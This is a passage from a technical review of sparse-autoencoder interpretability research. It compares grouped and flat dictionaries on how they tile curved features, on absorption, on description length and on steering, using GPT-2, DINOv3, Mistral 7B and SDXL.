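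The two groups in these splits mostly took perpendicular parts of the feature's subspace, as if one had the horizontal coordinate of a circle and the other the vertical one, so they aren't tiles in the usual sense. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two groups in each pair began to respond to the feature at about the same time, overlapped for a while, and then moved apart. The researchers suggest that each group gets its training signal from the inputs on which it fires, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other, but they say they don't fully understand the process.

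Halving or doubling the number of groups made no difference. Allowing more groups to be active made the results worse, and every feature was split when the limit was eight instead of four. This fits the circle calculation, since spare slots let two groups represent one feature without extra penalty. A selection rule that stops overlapping groups from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%.

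The same study also tested merging a flat dictionary's latents after training, a baseline missing from the comparisons by Fel and colleagues and by Dalili and Mahdavi. Individual latents recovered 36% of a feature's variance on average. The better of two automatic merging methods raised this to 65%, and the grouped autoencoder reached 77%. When some features tended to occur together, merging fell to 59% while the grouped autoencoder stayed at 77%. Better clustering might close some of the gap between merging and training with groups.

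In real networks, grouping may rearrange directions more than it reduces their number. In the public flat dictionary for Mistral 7B, 77 latents passed a test for month latents. Eight groups in Dalili and Mahdavi's grouped dictionary passed the same test, and two of them supplied 67% of the activity. But each group has eight latents, so the eight groups use 64 latents, and the grouped dictionary is half the size of the flat one. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained grouped autoencoders on two image models and found that most features were spread over several groups.

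### Gains and costs on GPT-2

In their main comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi give each GPT-2 dictionary 24,576 latents, about 120 of which are active per token. The grouped dictionary has 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active per token. They compare it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, which activate latents individually.

| Measure | Grouped | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
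| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7–37.5% |
| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4–55.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the autoencoder's output replaces the original activation. A score of 100% means no loss, so the grouped dictionary loses three to four times as much as the flat ones. For the interpretability score, a language model describes a latent or group, then uses the description to predict where that latent or group will fire.

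*Absorption* happens when a latent for a general property fails to fire because a more specific latent already represents that property. A latent for words that start with S, for example, might stay off on "snake" because a latent for snakes already includes that information. On the first-letter test, BatchTopK had an absorption score of 25.3%, against 11.3% for the grouped dictionary. But a word's first letter isn't a continuous feature, so we can infer little about tiling from this result. The grouped dictionary's advantage also depends on the settings. In five of the nine combinations of width and budget, at least one flat dictionary had less first-letter absorption.

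Concept families such as weekdays, months and colours are more relevant to the question. If each month has its own latent, the few latents chosen to represent "month" will miss some months, and the test counts the latents for those months as absorbing them. The grouped dictionary had the lowest absorption score in all nine combinations. It was also better at identifying which member of a family a text mentions, although that test left out ideal tiles.

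The grouped dictionary differs from the flat ones in several ways, any of which could affect absorption. It has signed codes and a rank penalty, and its training normalised the inputs and raised the learning rate gradually at the start.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of group size. Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents with different group sizes, keeping 120 latents active. The first row below is the flat TopK dictionary with the same number of latents.

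| Latents per group | Family absorption | First-letter absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat TopK) | 49.7% | 13.8% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 12.3% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 14.7% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 15.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 13.2% | 98.4% |

Groups of two also include the changes to signs and normalisation, yet they do no better on families than the flat dictionary. Wider groups do better, which suggests that grouping matters more than signs or normalisation. First-letter absorption hardly changes.

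This is the best evidence from a language model that group sparsity reduces fragmentation, but it has two weaknesses. The family test scores a whole group as one unit, so a wider group has an advantage because it contains more atoms. Scoring flat latents in merged groups of the same size would remove that advantage. The trend is also less regular at other budgets. With 240 active latents, groups of eight had more absorption than groups of six.

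### Shorter descriptions of DINOv3

Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries for DINOv3, a large image model, by the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the list of active groups, the numbers inside them, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

Grouping greatly reduces the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active. Specifying 16 active groups out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each group has three latents, the equivalent for a flat dictionary with the same atoms is specifying 48 latents out of 24,576, which takes 497 bits. However, the code must transmit all the numbers in an active group, even if only one of them matters.

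To explain 80% of the variance, which is enough for classifying images, the Grassmannian version needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and budget. Its best group size was two to four. For the version with a free encoder and decoder, it was one to three, so single directions were sometimes just as good. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any exact group size.

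The comparison keeps the number of units fixed, so a dictionary of three-latent groups has three times as many atoms and active coefficients as the flat dictionary. The bit count accounts for both differences, but a flat dictionary with the same number of atoms would be a better comparison for studying tiling.

To see how many dimensions a typical feature uses, Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 latents per group and measured the stable rank, which is the total variance of a group's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. The stable rank levelled off at about three, and they conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions.

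Their effective rank, a measure based on the entropy of the variances, was much larger, at 60–66% of the available dimensions for two of the three versions, or about ten out of 16. Both figures can be right. If one direction holds a third of the variance and 15 others share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. "Two to four" therefore describes how concentrated the variance is, not how many directions a group uses.

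### Groups of the wrong size

Group sparsity doesn't stop unrelated features from sharing a group. A group of three latents can perfectly represent three single-direction features, and if two of them occur together, they need only one active group instead of two. The group penalty is therefore too low for unrelated features that share a group, whereas penalising single latents puts too high a penalty on a circular feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found groups containing up to three single-direction features.

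Jerpelea and Ananthram offered groups of one, two and three latents and let training sort the features among them. The largest groups made up most of the selections because they tend to have greater lengths, but dividing each length by the square root of the group's size favoured the smallest groups too much. Two other rules also failed. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a correct assignment would have had a lower loss than groups of equal size, but training didn't find it.

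The rank penalty only partly solves the problem. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on synthetic data with groups of ten latents. Groups that represented a single direction should have had an effective rank of one, but they had 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it.

One of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional code. The group could hold a single feature for time or several separate features. Independent component analysis of the codes could help distinguish these cases, because it would find clear axes if the group held several rare and independent directions.

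Mixed groups also appear in image models. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) trained grouped autoencoders on DINOv3 and had language models judge whether the image regions that most strongly activate a group had something specific in common. When object labels guided both the starting atoms and the training, 93% of the pairs did, compared with 68% when the labels guided only the training. Some mixing was unavoidable with only 75 groups, but the comparison shows that the starting atoms affect what ends up in a group.

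### What tiles are good for

The discussion so far has treated tiling as a defect, but local codes have advantages of their own. Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009), in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, used them to turn a nonlinear problem into a linear one. They place anchor points v along a manifold and write each data point x as a weighted average of nearby anchors. A smooth function f is then approximately

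f(x) ≈ Σ γ_v(x) f(v),

where γ_v(x) is the weight of anchor v, and the weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, however curved f may be. If the anchors reproduce x exactly, the error is at most proportional to the average squared distance to the anchors in use, with each distance weighted by |γ_v(x)|. The number of anchors needed depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension, not on the size of the surrounding space.

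A quantity such as cos 3θ goes through three full cycles as θ goes round the circle once. A linear readout from the coordinates cos θ and sin θ can't predict it at all, but a linear readout from 24 local weights predicts it to within about 0.07 everywhere.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, with 128 anchors and 500 labelled points. The typical error was 0.20 with local codes and 4.66 with ordinary sparse coding, which uses an L1 penalty. They conclude that the benefit comes from locality, and that sparsity helps only when it also makes the codes local. Their method multiplies each weight's penalty by the squared distance to the anchor, whereas a plain L1 penalty doesn't depend on distance. On a Swiss roll, points on different turns can lie in the same direction from the origin, so an atom that responds to a narrow range of directions can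 still respond to distant parts of the sheet.

This advantage applies to a researcher who fits linear probes to the latents, not to the network, which uses the original activations and has its own nonlinear layers. A researcher can also compute any set of local responses from a group's two coordinates, but can't recover the exact position from tiles that don't overlap.

Neuroscience has precedents for both tiling and grouping. In a population code, as in tiling, many neurons with overlapping ranges respond to the same quantity, and their graded responses together give its value. Fel and colleagues mention that people can judge position more finely than the spacing of their visual detectors, which the overlap makes possible. They also cite a 2018 proof by Sengupta and colleagues that tiling is optimal for a network that preserves similarities between its inputs, although the proof covers only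 one manifold at a time. The visual cortex also has complex cells, which respond to an edge whatever its phase, much as the length of a group's code does not depend on the position within the group.

Tiles are also easier to label. "Fires on Monday" fully describes one latent, but a group for time needs a label that gives its range and how its values are arranged. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest this as a possible reason for their groups' lower interpretability score.

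### Steering along a feature

Researchers also use dictionaries to *steer* a network, which means changing an activation and watching how the output responds. Adjusting a single tile works poorly for this. Suppose a unit circle has eight evenly spaced tiles and the network's activation lies at 0°, on one of them. Increasing that tile's activation moves the point outwards, off the circle. Switching on the tile at 45° as well, at full strength, gives a point at 22.5° whose length is 1.85 instead of 1. To stay on the circle, the researcher has to lower the first tile's activation while raising the second's, so that both are 0.54 at the halfway point.

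With a group, the researcher can rotate the two coordinates and keep the length fixed. But a group supplies only the plane, and the researcher still has to find the curve within it, because a straight line between opposite points would pass through the centre. Fel and colleagues did this for SDXL, an image generator, by fitting a flexible grid to the activations that a group produces on real inputs. Moving across the grid changed the shape of a pretzel or the brim of a hat in small steps. They argue that such moves avoid unrealistic activations, but they support this with example images rather than a measured comparison with flat latents.

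Dalili and Mahdavi measured a group's effect on the output of Mistral 7B. They replaced the month in a sentence with an unrelated noun and added the group's average contribution for months at that word. At double strength, this raised the probability that the model would continue with a month from 5.6% to 78.7%, while a random vector of the same length raised it only to 5.9%. This shows that the group affects the model's output. But the average is a single direction that promotes months in general, so the experiment doesn't use the group's main advantage. A harder test would be to turn March into April by rotating the group's code, then attempt the same change with the best pair of tiles from a flat dictionary.
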